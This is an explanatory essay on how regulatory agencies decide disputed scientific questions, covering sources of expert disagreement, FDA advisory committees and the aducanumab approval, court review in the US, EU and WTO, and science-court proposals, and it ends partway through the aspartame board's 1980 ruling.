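# How regulators decide technical questions when experts disagree

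## Why regulators must act before experts agree

Regulatory agencies decide whether to allow drugs, pesticides, food additives and hazardous experiments. Many of these decisions depend on technical questions that scientists have not settled. Since the 1970s, governments and scholars have proposed procedures for such cases, from court-like hearings between opposing scientists to panels of randomly chosen citizens. Which procedure helps depends on why the experts disagree, which is often hard for outsiders to tell.

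In a hypothetical case, a company asks a food agency to approve a preservative that keeps bread fresh for an extra week, and the agency must answer by 30 June. The main evidence is a feeding study in which 9 of 50 rats on a high dose developed liver tumours, compared with 3 of 50 rats that ate none. People would eat about a thousandth of that dose. Some toxicologists read the study as a warning and want the agency to refuse approval, while others who are equally qualified see nothing in it that justifies refusal.

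The agency cannot avoid the decision by asking for more time. Delay acts as a ban if the law keeps new additives off the market until approval, and as permission if bakers already use the preservative. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, argued that scientists can wait indefinitely for a correct answer, while policymakers sometimes need a decision more than they need the right one. He noted that delay over a suspect additive can add cancer cases and prolong the disruption for the firms that make or use it.

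In 1970 Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". Over the next 20 years the agency listed only eight chemicals and issued standards for seven, according to *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a review by the National Research Council, the advisory arm of the US national academies. A major cause of the delay was the legal wording, which many commentators thought barred EPA from considering costs and might force it to set a limit of zero for nearly every carcinogen. In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 chemicals into the law.

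### Estimating a risk and deciding about it

Regulators use the term risk assessment for estimating what harm could occur, how likely it is and how severe it would be. Deciding what to do about that harm is risk management, which requires value judgements as well as estimates. For the preservative, regulators would estimate how many extra cancers to expect among people who eat the bread, then decide whether that number is tolerable in exchange for less waste and cheaper loaves. Martin argued that scientists may be well placed to say how large a risk smoking creates, but are no better qualified than anyone else to say whether it is acceptable.

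After a court ruling in 1987, EPA adopted two benchmarks for cancer risk that no experiment could have produced. It presumed that an added lifetime risk of about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person, and it aimed to bring as many people as possible below 1 in 1 million.

Assessment and management are harder to separate in practice. In 1983 a National Research Council committee recommended that agencies keep the two distinct in concept, but it rejected a proposal to give assessment to a separate scientific body and thought physical separation unwise. It also recognised that assessors constantly have to choose among several scientifically plausible methods with no definitive ground for picking one, and it called this a "science-policy choice". Martin had the same worry. A modeller who assigns a value to a quantity that nobody has measured has already decided how to proceed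 in ignorance, and an official who sees only the final number will not know that.

### Five ways to disagree over the same file

Missing data is the simplest source of disagreement. Nobody has followed people who ate the preservative for thirty years, so each group of toxicologists fills the gap with its own guess. Sometimes the data exist but only one side has them. Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Why do experts disagree?*, point out that businesses can have reasons to withhold what they know. Other gaps will remain however much money is spent on research. An added risk of 1 in 1 million is too small to detect in a study with 50 rats in each group, or even 5,000.

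The toxicologists may also hold rival models of how risk changes with dose. The tumour rate was 12 percentage points higher in rats on the high dose than in the others. If the added risk is proportional to dose, a person who eats a thousandth as much has an added risk of about 1 in 8,000. If the preservative does no harm below some threshold, and the person's dose is below it, the added risk is zero. (Both figures assume that people respond as rats do.) The choice of model alone could therefore decide whether the preservative exceeds EPA's 1-in-10,000 benchmark. Scientists have long disagreed about thresholds. In the 1950s two US government scientists set safe intakes for food chemicals by dividing the dose that had no observed effect in animals by 100, which assumes a threshold. Researchers who studied cancers caused by radiation developed models without one. EPA's 1986 guidelines made a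 no-threshold method the default for carcinogens, so anyone who wanted to use a different model had to justify it.

A third possibility is that the two groups demand different standards of proof. If the preservative did nothing, chance alone would put nine or more of the twelve tumours in the treated group about six times in a hundred. A toxicologist who follows the customary 5 per cent limit will report no significant effect; one who accepts 7 per cent will report a hazard. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), observes that the 5 per cent convention treats a substance as safe by default and a false alarm as a worse error than a missed danger. A regulator might reasonably relax it to 7 per cent, he argues, or presume the substance unsafe, though a limit of 45 per cent would be useless because it could hardly tell an effect from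 luck. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". Whether scientists should weigh the social costs of such errors when they set their standards is itself a live dispute, which Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) take up in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*

Experts who accept the same data, model and standard can still disagree because they start from different assumptions. Some expect the preservative to be harmful because a related chemical causes cancer, while others think the two chemicals are too different for that to matter. Deroover and colleagues describe a real case in which experts on the health effects of wine disagree about how far studies of alcohol in general apply to wine.

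Finally, the groups may differ in their values. Both might accept the figure of 1 in 8,000 and still disagree about whether longer-lasting bread is worth the risk. Robert and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis*, divide such disputes into questions of who counts, what counts and how much each counts. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Risk* (1989), a guide to controversies over hazards, gives the example of ethylene dibromide, a chemical once used to protect stored grain. Failing to ban it looks more callous if a ban would only have cut producers' profits than if consumers would have paid more for food. Fischhoff thinks few risk controversies are only about the size of the risk, and that in many the main dispute is about benefits or political power.

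Conflicts of interest can contribute to any of the five. Miller describes a 2001 experiment on corn genetically modified to produce a toxin against rootworms. Almost all the ladybirds that ate it had died after eight days. In a follow-up experiment, the researcher, who worked for the industry, stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybirds. In this case the conflict of interest led to missing data. It can also lead researchers to choose a convenient model or a demanding standard of proof. But financial interest is a poor guide to who is wrong. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who attack childhood vaccines, are arguing against the financial interests of drug companies. A conflict of interest is a reason for an agency to check the stopping date and the choice of model, but not enough to reject a study without checking.

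### Asking what would change each side's mind

The agency can largely tell these sources of disagreement apart by asking each group what finding would change its mind, and whether it would still disagree with its opponents about the decision if the facts were settled.

Suppose both groups of toxicologists reply that their view depends on whether tumours appear at a tenth of the dose. That question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change a disputant's view of the main issue, but the groups lack the data to answer it. The agency could sponsor an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together, agreeing beforehand which results would count for which side. A new feeding study will not be ready by 30 June, so in the meantime the agency could use structured expert judgement, a formal method of collecting and combining experts' numerical estimates. This method also suits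 disagreements that come from different starting assumptions, because the estimates show how far apart the groups were before they read the file.

The replies might instead show that the groups would draw opposite conclusions from the same new result, because one believes in a threshold and the other does not. Their dispute is then a factual one about which model is right, and debating it would help more than another rat study. In a science court, opposing experts argue such a question before neutral scientists, who publish findings. If the agency has already drafted an assessment that relies on one model, it could hold a red-team/blue-team review, in which one group attacks the assessment and another defends it.

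The cautious toxicologists may instead say that six in a hundred is worrying enough, while their opponents say they would change their minds if a repeat of the study got the figure below five. The two groups then agree on what the evidence is but disagree about how much is needed to refuse the product. Another experiment might satisfy both, but how sure the agency must be before refusing a product is a policy question that the agency has to answer, preferably in advance. The 1983 committee wanted agencies to publish their default assumptions so that nobody could suspect them of adjusting the method to reach a result they already wanted.

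If a toxicologist would reject the preservative even after proof that it was harmless, because bread does not need it, no study will settle the disagreement. Robert and Zeckhauser recommend further investigation for disputes about facts and compromise for disputes about values. To learn what an informed public would accept, the agency could commission a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they study an issue, discuss it and question experts.

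The test has an obvious weakness, which is that people may not answer honestly. Robert and Zeckhauser note that advocates often present a difference in values as a difference over data or models, because it is hard to talk anyone out of their values, and that analysts who expect this of others begin to slant their own work. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, saw a similar danger when he tried to promote an exchange between opposing experts on high-voltage power lines. A referee cannot force hostile parties to cooperate, and each side may word its claims so that nobody can properly test them. The questions are still worth asking, because a group that commits itself to a deciding result has something to lose if the result goes the other way. If a group cannot name such a result, the agency at least learns that more research is unlikely to change the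 group's position.

### Real and manufactured controversies

The discussion so far has assumed that experts really disagree. *Manufactured scientific controversy* (Ceccarelli, 2011) defines a manufactured controversy as one in which someone claims that scientists are still debating a question on which they overwhelmingly agree, in order to promote or delay a policy. A tobacco executive once wrote, "Doubt is our product." An agency that treats such a dispute as genuine may postpone a decision for years and spend public money investigating a settled question.

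Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, offers four tests that an official can use to judge whether a scientific controversy is genuine without mastering the science. The claim's proponents must try to make it fit with existing science as far as possible. The person who started the dispute must have relevant expertise, which may come from long practice as well as formal training. Someone must have done research that supports the claim. Experts in the field must still be arguing about it. Weinel considers a controversy counterfeit if it fails any one of these tests.

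Weinel's cases show what is at stake. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested at a press conference that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. The event publicised an article on 12 children in which he and his co-authors had written that they had not proved a link. In Weinel's view, the claim fails because it lacks research to support it. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, called the drug AZT too toxic to give to pregnant women with HIV, although a trial had found that it roughly halved transmission to their babies. Mbeki had relied almost entirely on his own reading, much of it online. The dispute lasted until 2003, when courts forced his government to supply the drug.

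The hardest requirement to check is that experts still disagree. In the early 1990s the physicist Joseph Weber lobbied Congress against funding a large gravitational-wave observatory, claiming that his own much cheaper detectors were just as sensitive, and he had published papers supporting the claim. His colleagues had rejected it in the 1980s, but they did so in conference discussions and put almost nothing in print. A congressional aide who searched the library would have thought the question was still open. Only people in the field could have corrected that impression, and the aide would have needed to know whom to ask.

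The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real dispute as a fake one. *Bullshit in SciPol* (2023) describes critics who fear the consequences of accepting a claim but, instead of saying so, declare that the evidence falls short of "sound science". They confuse a disagreement about the burden of proof with junk research. The toxicologists who favour the preservative could easily dismiss the rat study this way, since its result misses the customary limit by about one percentage point.

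An agency therefore shapes the outcome when it decides whom to count as an expert. The preservative will look safe to specialists who believe in thresholds and like a carcinogen to those who do not, so an agency that consults only one group will hear little disagreement. The same problem arises with artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act leaves much of its detail to technical standards, and Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025), argues that the industry-led process of writing them determines whose expertise matters and which harms regulators will notice. Most agencies make this choice when they appoint an advisory committee, a group of outside experts whose advice usually does not bind the agency.

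## The usual procedure: advisory committees, written reasons and judicial review

Most agencies handle disputed technical questions in much the same way. Officials put a written question to a committee of outside experts, which responds with a report or a vote. The officials then decide, publish their reasons and may have to defend the decision in court. In the preservative case, the food agency would send the rat study to a panel of toxicologists in the spring, hear their advice in public and decide by 30 June. A court might review that decision a year or more later.

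The best evidence on how regulators use advisory committees comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because its committees vote in public and researchers can compare the votes with the agency's later decisions.

### Writing the question and choosing the advisers

The agency words the question, and the wording can determine whether a disagreement shows up. Toxicologists who disagree about the preservative would all agree that the tumour result misses the customary 5 per cent limit. They would vote unanimously if the agency asked only about that, but would split if it asked whether the study gives enough reason to refuse approval.

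In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) measured a milder effect of wording. They read how members of FDA's cancer-drug committee explained their votes between 2008 and 2022, looking for signs that a member had struggled to decide. They estimated that about 4 per cent of members struggled when FDA asked directly whether it should approve a drug, and about 9 per cent when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, which is nearly the same question. About 19 per cent struggled when FDA asked whether to withdraw or keep an approved use. One member believed that a drug worked and deserved approval, and complained of having to vote on its benefits and risks instead.

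In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs how agencies choose and use outside advisers. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the agency must protect the committee's advice from undue influence by special interests or by the officials who appointed it. The agency must also announce meetings in advance, open them to the public with limited exceptions, keep detailed minutes and release the papers that members saw. These requirements do much to preserve dissent, since anyone can later read who objected and why.

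The duty of balance is much weaker. The Act does not define which points of view count, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce the requirement. A panel on the preservative could have equal numbers of industry and consumer nominees and still include only people who believe in thresholds.

A dispute in 2026 illustrates the problem. FDA asked a committee whether pharmacies should be free to make certain peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote as treatments. Three years earlier the agency had barred pharmacies from making four of them because of safety concerns. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported that some of the panelists FDA had chosen promoted peptides. BioCentury (2026), in *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility*, counted seven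 members with ties to peptide businesses. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that in July a narrow majority recommended allowing all four, although nobody had rigorously tested them for their supposed uses. Officials could defend such a panel as adding a viewpoint that earlier panels had left out, and the Act gives critics few grounds for rebutting that defense.

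FDA committees must include a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives. These members rarely take money from drug companies themselves, but many belong to organisations that do, which makes their ties harder to see. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites an estimate that 83 per cent of the largest patient organisations receive donations from drug, device and biotechnology companies.

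An agency can also try to avoid the Act by consulting experts one at a time, because an appeals court held in 1993 that the Act covers people who advise as a group, not a collection of individuals. In July 2025 FDA began holding "expert panels" whose members gave short separate talks and did not deliberate on questions from the agency. FDA did not screen the members for conflicts of interest beforehand. Two Harvard researchers, Joseph Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, argue that the panels may violate the Act and that FDA seemed to pick many of the speakers for their known views (Craven 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*). Genevieve Kanter, a policy scholar not involved in their paper, told Craven that people who follow FDA generally think the panels are unlawful, but that hardly anyone would gain enough from a lawsuit to bring one. Courts do consider what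 a group did as well as what the government calls it. A federal judge, Young (2025), rejected the government's claim that its Climate Working Group had merely exchanged information with officials.

### What a vote records and how often FDA follows it

A vote count doesn't show how sure the members were. One member of the cancer-drug committee described a decision as "51-49 in my head", but that vote counted as much as any other. Such cases seem uncommon. Members gave reasons for 990 of the 1,021 votes that Greenberg and colleagues examined, and only 92 of those statements, or 9.3 per cent, showed difficulty deciding. The researchers conclude that yes-or-no voting usually captures what members think. Still, a member can be confident about how to vote and have reservations that appear only in the transcript, which far fewer people read than the result.

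FDA does not have to follow the vote, but it usually does. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time. In three-quarters of those cases the agency was more restrictive than its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered only prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021. FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, so it departed from 12 per cent. Here the agency looked more permissive than its advisers, because it eventually approved 20 of the 60 new drugs they had voted against and failed to approve only 5 of the 147 they had supported.

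Much of this apparent conflict comes from how long the researchers followed the drugs after the vote. After one year, FDA had yet to approve 22 of the 149 new drugs in Daval's study with favourable votes and had approved 8 of the 66 with unfavourable ones. Nearly three-quarters of the departures were therefore restrictive, which is close to Zhang's result. FDA later approved many of the delayed drugs, sometimes after new evidence arrived. The median wait for drugs that FDA approved was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. FDA seldom called the committee back, so advisers who had voted against a drug usually had no chance to comment on the new data.

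Zhang and colleagues found that FDA departed from its advisers more often when they were divided, and also when the question was the safety of products already on the market. RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree* reports that FDA departed from the committee's advice after 13 of 27 meetings about safety measures. In 12 of those 13 cases, FDA had done less within a year than the committee recommended.

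A high rate of agreement does not prove that committees have much influence. FDA may agree with its advisers because it finds them persuasive, but Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may be predicting what the agency already intends to do, or that FDA may set up the committee to favour the result it wants. The agency also chooses which disputes to send to committees. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study Daval cites found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021.

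### Aducanumab

The best-known departure concerns aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 because neither seemed likely to succeed. With three more months of data, ENGAGE still failed, but patients on the high dose in EMERGE had done better than those on placebo. *Conventional Versus New Treatment* calls the clinical importance of that difference questionable.

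FDA's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. The clinical review found EMERGE exceptionally persuasive and did not consider ENGAGE serious evidence against it. The agency's statistician, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and wanted another study, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, a report on the committee's November 2020 meeting.

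FDA first asked the committee to judge EMERGE "independently and without regard for" ENGAGE. Even then, one member found strong evidence that the drug worked, eight did not and two were uncertain, according to Medthority's *FDA Advisory Committee negative towards aducanumab treatment for mild Alzheimer’s disease* (2020). Seven members saw no support in a smaller earlier study, and four were uncertain. Five accepted that aducanumab affected the underlying biology of the disease, and six were uncertain. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reported that when FDA asked whether, given all the other evidence, EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness, ten members said no and one was uncertain. Members also accused the agency of presenting the analyses in a biased way, according to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as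 it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020).

In June 2021 FDA approved the drug on a different ground. It used accelerated approval, which allows the agency to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* notes that FDA had not asked the committee whether amyloid qualified as a surrogate. The advisers' objection therefore remained on the record but did not determine the decision. Three of them resigned, and some complained that the process had "made a mockery" of their role. FDA's acting commissioner asked for an independent investigation of the agency staff's contacts with Biogen.

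The advisers may have been wrong about the evidence. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* argues that the statistical review contained several mistaken inferences, which later papers and news stories repeated. It finds the clinical review's statistical approach more defensible, but says that review dismissed ENGAGE too readily. The paper blames much of the controversy on the differences between the two reviews, each of which appealed to readers who already agreed with it. Even if the paper is right, FDA had seven months to call the committee back and ask about amyloid.

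The FDA gave Biogen up to nine years to complete a trial to confirm that aducanumab helped patients. The results might have settled the argument, but in January 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial early.

### Changes at FDA in 2025 and 2026

FDA's leaders largely stopped using drug advisory committees in 2025 and started using them again in 2026. In April 2025 FDA said it would bar employees of the companies it regulates from serving as committee members wherever the law allowed. In September the head of its drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said the agency "would like to get away" from having panels vote on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that he called the meetings redundant and a great deal of work. FDA convened no committee on a drug application between July 2025 and 30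 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

The agency also went against three of the seven votes its committees took in 2025, compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports these figures from the investment bank Jefferies. Seven votes are too few to establish a change in behaviour. If the underlying rate were still 16 per cent, the agency would go against three or more of seven votes by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

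The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, brought back the routine use of committees. On 29 July, one of them voted against Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). FDA rejected the therapy in November, but gave "serious data integrity violations" as its reason (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

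The next day's meeting was about a melanoma treatment from Replimune that FDA had rejected twice. The evidence was a trial without a comparison group. The committee voted 10 to 3 that its results could be evaluated and were clinically meaningful (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). FDA's own scientists had argued against this view. A week later the agency approved the drug, on condition that a larger trial succeeds (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*). A committee can evidently help an agency change its mind, although the aducanumab case might suggest otherwise.

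The committees' membership is still uncertain. The committee that considered both treatments had only four standing members shortly before it met, and FDA could wait until two days before the meeting to name the others, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*. On 30 September FDA began a national search for scientific members and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) then reported that Diamantas had resigned with effect from 4 December and that Sara Brenner would replace him. Brenner is FDA's third leader of the year, and the future of the restored committees now rests with her.

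### Dissent among an agency's own staff

Outside advisers see only part of the disagreement. FDA publishes a package of internal reviews for each new drug it approves. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read all 174 packages from 2011 to 2015 and found disagreement among staff in 42 of them (24 per cent). In 12 packages, staff disagreed about whether to approve the drug at all, and in 11 of those cases FDA attached conditions such as further studies after approval. Dissenters may therefore have influenced the terms of approval after losing the argument over approval itself, though the study did not test that.

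The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because the packages cover only drugs that FDA approved and contain only the objections that somebody wrote down. FDA has since replaced the separate published reviews by each discipline with a single integrated one. MacGregor and colleagues question whether the public will still be able to see when a statistician and a division director disagree.

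The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, gives its staff formal ways to dissent. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can decline to concur and attach written reasons. If the agency has already taken a position, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A manager then appoints a panel, normally of three people who had no part in the original decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places. The panel investigates and reports to a senior manager, who must answer the employee in writing. The employee can appeal to a more senior official and can ask the agency to make the file public.

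Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the channel in 2013. He argued that new estimates of shaking from nearby earthquake faults cast doubt on the plant's compliance with its licence, and that the plant should not operate until the NRC had resolved the matter. The panel disagreed, and in 2014 the agency's senior staff official rejected his appeal. Peck received a reasoned reply, which he might not have received at another organisation. But the people who judged his objection worked for the agency he was criticising, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether their judgement was correct or just reflected loyalty to the agency.

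### What American courts require

Anyone harmed by a decision can usually ask a federal court to review it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside informal decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and formal ones that lack "substantial evidence". In practice, judges ask whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its choice sensibly, without trying to work out which scientists are right.

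The Supreme Court gave agencies wide latitude in *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983). The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, and an environmental group objected that nobody could know this. The Court upheld the assumption, reasoning that the NRC had openly considered the uncertainty and that a court must be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

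*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) concerned a disagreement between experts. State biologists had warned that a dam in Oregon would harm fish more than the Army Corps of Engineers expected, but the Corps declined to prepare a further environmental study. The Court held that an agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts" even if a judge would find the other side more persuasive. The food agency could therefore approve or refuse the preservative on the same evidence, and either decision would probably survive judicial review if the agency gave careful reasons.

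For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but it left deference on factual findings in place. The Court reinforced that deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a proposed railway in Utah. It told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about how far such a review should reach. Because the statute at issue governs only environmental reviews, it is less clear how much the ruling will help agencies in other areas.

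For the preservative, a court would defer to the agency on whether the added risk is closer to 1 in 8,000 or to zero, but would decide for itself whether a law that permits only "safe" additives allows any added risk of cancer. The long argument over EPA's "ample margin of safety" was also about what a law meant, and courts today would give an agency's own interpretation less weight.

*Informed Judicial Decisionmaking*, which Trubatch wrote in 1985 while working as a lawyer at the NRC, warns that an agency may gloss over uncertainty and that a deferential judge, who checks only the procedure, is unlikely to notice. Each side in a lawsuit also looks for the experts with the most extreme opinions, and neither admits the limits of its case. Reading up on the science is slow, and judges may not privately consult outside experts about a pending case. Trubatch mentions that Judge Patricia Wald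 read twelve library books to understand a hydroelectric dam but could not have even a short conversation with a specialist uninvolved in the case. He proposed a judicial office of technical staff who could find where an agency had been forced to make an assumption, so that judges could ask whether the assumption was reasonable.

### European and world trade law

European Union courts require more from an authority that rejects its advisers' conclusions. In 1998 the EU's governments, acting through the Council, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers gave to animals to speed their growth. They feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health. The manufacturer sued, and the court upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (T-13/99, 2002).

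The judges held that scientists have no democratic mandate, so political institutions may depart from their advice. But an institution that does so must give reasons at a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion" it rejects. It can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of equal weight. American law has no general rule of this kind, though some statutes come close. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires EPA to explain any important difference between the air quality standards it proposes and the recommendations of its scientific advisers.

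The EU also has a rule for scientific bodies that contradict each other. Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002 requires the European Food Safety Authority to watch for conflicts between its opinions and those of similar organisations. If it has a substantive disagreement with another EU body, the two must either resolve it or publish a joint document that sets out the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data, as happened with bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. A split within a single committee does not trigger this duty, so the rule would not apply to the toxicologists if they all sat on one panel.

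When a health measure blocks imports, World Trade Organization (WTO) law requires the government to base it on a risk assessment. The United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in *EC–Hormones* (1998) the WTO's Appellate Body considered whether the risk assessment rule requires governments to follow the majority of scientists. It said that a government may act in good faith on a minority view from "qualified and respected sources".

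Europe lost anyway, because its studies covered the cancer risk of hormones in general and included too little about residues in meat. One expert had suggested that such meat might cause about one case of breast cancer in a million women, but he had not studied the residues himself, and the Appellate Body thought his opinion alone was not enough. Toxicologists who distrust the preservative only because a related chemical causes cancer would face the same objection.

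*EC–Biotech* (2006) arose because the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops between 1999 and 2003. A WTO panel found that this general moratorium had caused "undue delay" in breach of trade rules. It also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on particular crops. WTO law allows provisional measures when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed these products and found no grounds for a ban. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe. It accepted that a government may be more cautious when scientists have low confidence in an assessment, but disagreement alone did not show that the evidence was insufficient.

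### What the usual procedure leaves unresolved

The usual procedure is good at producing decisions for which someone is accountable. A named official makes the decision, often by a deadline, and has to give reasons. Openness rules keep much of the argument on record for anyone who wants to reopen it. Courts generally let agencies act before the experts agree. Otherwise, either group of toxicologists could block a decision on the preservative by continuing to object.

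The procedure is much weaker at resolving the disagreement itself. Committee members can listen to both sides, vote and explain their votes without anyone asking what evidence would change their minds. Before the aducanumab meeting, nobody required FDA's clinical and statistical reviewers to write a joint account of where their analyses differed. Article 30 requires something similar, but only of institutions. Judges will strike down a decision with poor reasons, but a mistaken decision can stand for years if it is well explained.

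To narrow a dispute between experts, an agency has to add a step in which they answer each other before it decides. The FDA tried this in 1980, when it sent the dispute over the sweetener aspartame to a board of independent scientists.

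## Science courts

The aspartame board closely resembled a procedure that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had been promoting since 1967. He was worried about what he called mixed decisions, in which a government must combine unsettled science with a political or moral choice. Agencies usually took these to advisory committees, but he objected that committee members often arrived with their minds made up and rarely had to account for themselves in public. As Jurs explains in *Science Court* (2010), Kantrowitz wanted an institution that would separate the scientific question from the political one, keep those who judged the science apart from those who argued about it, and publish its findings. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of scientific judges to the proposal.

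Kantrowitz called this the Institution for Scientific Judgment. A journalist renamed it the "science court" in 1976, and the name stuck. Mazur (*The Science Court*, 1993) thinks the name did the idea lasting harm because it suggested a return to Galileo's time, when authorities could dictate that the sun went round the earth.

### The 1976 design

In 1976 a White House task force, chaired by Kantrowitz and including Mazur, worked out the details of the science court. In the preservative example, the court's organisers would first replace the policy question of whether bakers may use the preservative with a factual one, such as whether people who eat the bread have a higher risk of liver cancer. Interested groups would then apply to argue each side, and the court would choose among them much as the government chooses contractors.

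The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields, perhaps a liver pathologist and a biostatistician. Nobody who did research on the disputed question or had an evident bias could serve. A referee would keep order. The task force wanted the referee to be a scientist too, with a lawyer to advise.

Before the hearing, each side would send its opponents a list of the facts it relied on. Any statement the opponents accepted would go straight into the final report. The two sides would argue about the remaining statements in public and cross-examine each other. Both groups of toxicologists would presumably accept the tumour counts, leaving the judges with the argument about thresholds. Mazur considers the exchange of lists the task force's most important addition, because it would produce something useful before any debate.

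The judges' report would list the accepted statements, rule on the contested ones and identify any that nobody could yet decide. It could suggest further research, but it would have no legal force and would not recommend approving or refusing the preservative. The task force had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field 2000, *Pursuing Transparency Through Science Courts*), but hoped to give officials a defensible technical basis for urgent decisions.

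About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its best-known critic but ended up endorsing a trial. By January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed one. Jimmy Carter had supported the principle, but his administration let the project drop after he took office. Kantrowitz concluded that Washington did not want "an institution that might not be easy to control".

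He did claim two smaller successes. By his account, the threat of a science court brought opposing experts together over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and professional societies then changed their advice. He also said federal energy officials had used the format to compare fusion reactor designs.

### The aspartame board

FDA first approved aspartame in July 1974, for dry foods such as breakfast cereal and powdered drinks. The approval drew objections from John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a lawyer who also represented a consumer group. They gave up their right to a formal evidentiary hearing on condition that FDA appoint a Public Board of Inquiry of three outside scientists, a procedure the agency had never used before. The board had to wait until 1980 because investigators found problems in the records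 of the manufacturer, G.D. Searle, and auditors spent more than two years checking 15 aspartame studies before accepting them as authentic.

FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), the commissioner's final decision, reports that Olney, Searle and FDA's Bureau of Foods, which supported approval, all nominated candidates for the board. The acting commissioner chose Walle Nauta, a brain scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as chairman. The other members were Peter Lampert, a pathologist at the University of California, San Diego, and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT.

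FDA asked the board whether aspartame, alone or with the flavouring glutamate, could damage the brain or disturb the hormones it regulates. Olney later raised a second concern, that aspartame might cause brain tumours in rats, and the commissioner added it to the agenda although the Bureau disagreed with Olney. The board also had to say whether FDA should allow the sweetener, given its answers to these questions, and with what labels. Kantrowitz would not have let scientific judges answer that last question.

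The board held three days of hearings in January and February 1980 and ruled on 1 October. It dismissed the fear that aspartame could cause brain damage. A 60-kilogram adult would have to swallow about 600 tablets at one sitting to raise one of aspartame's components to the level that regulators treated as unsafe in pregnancy.

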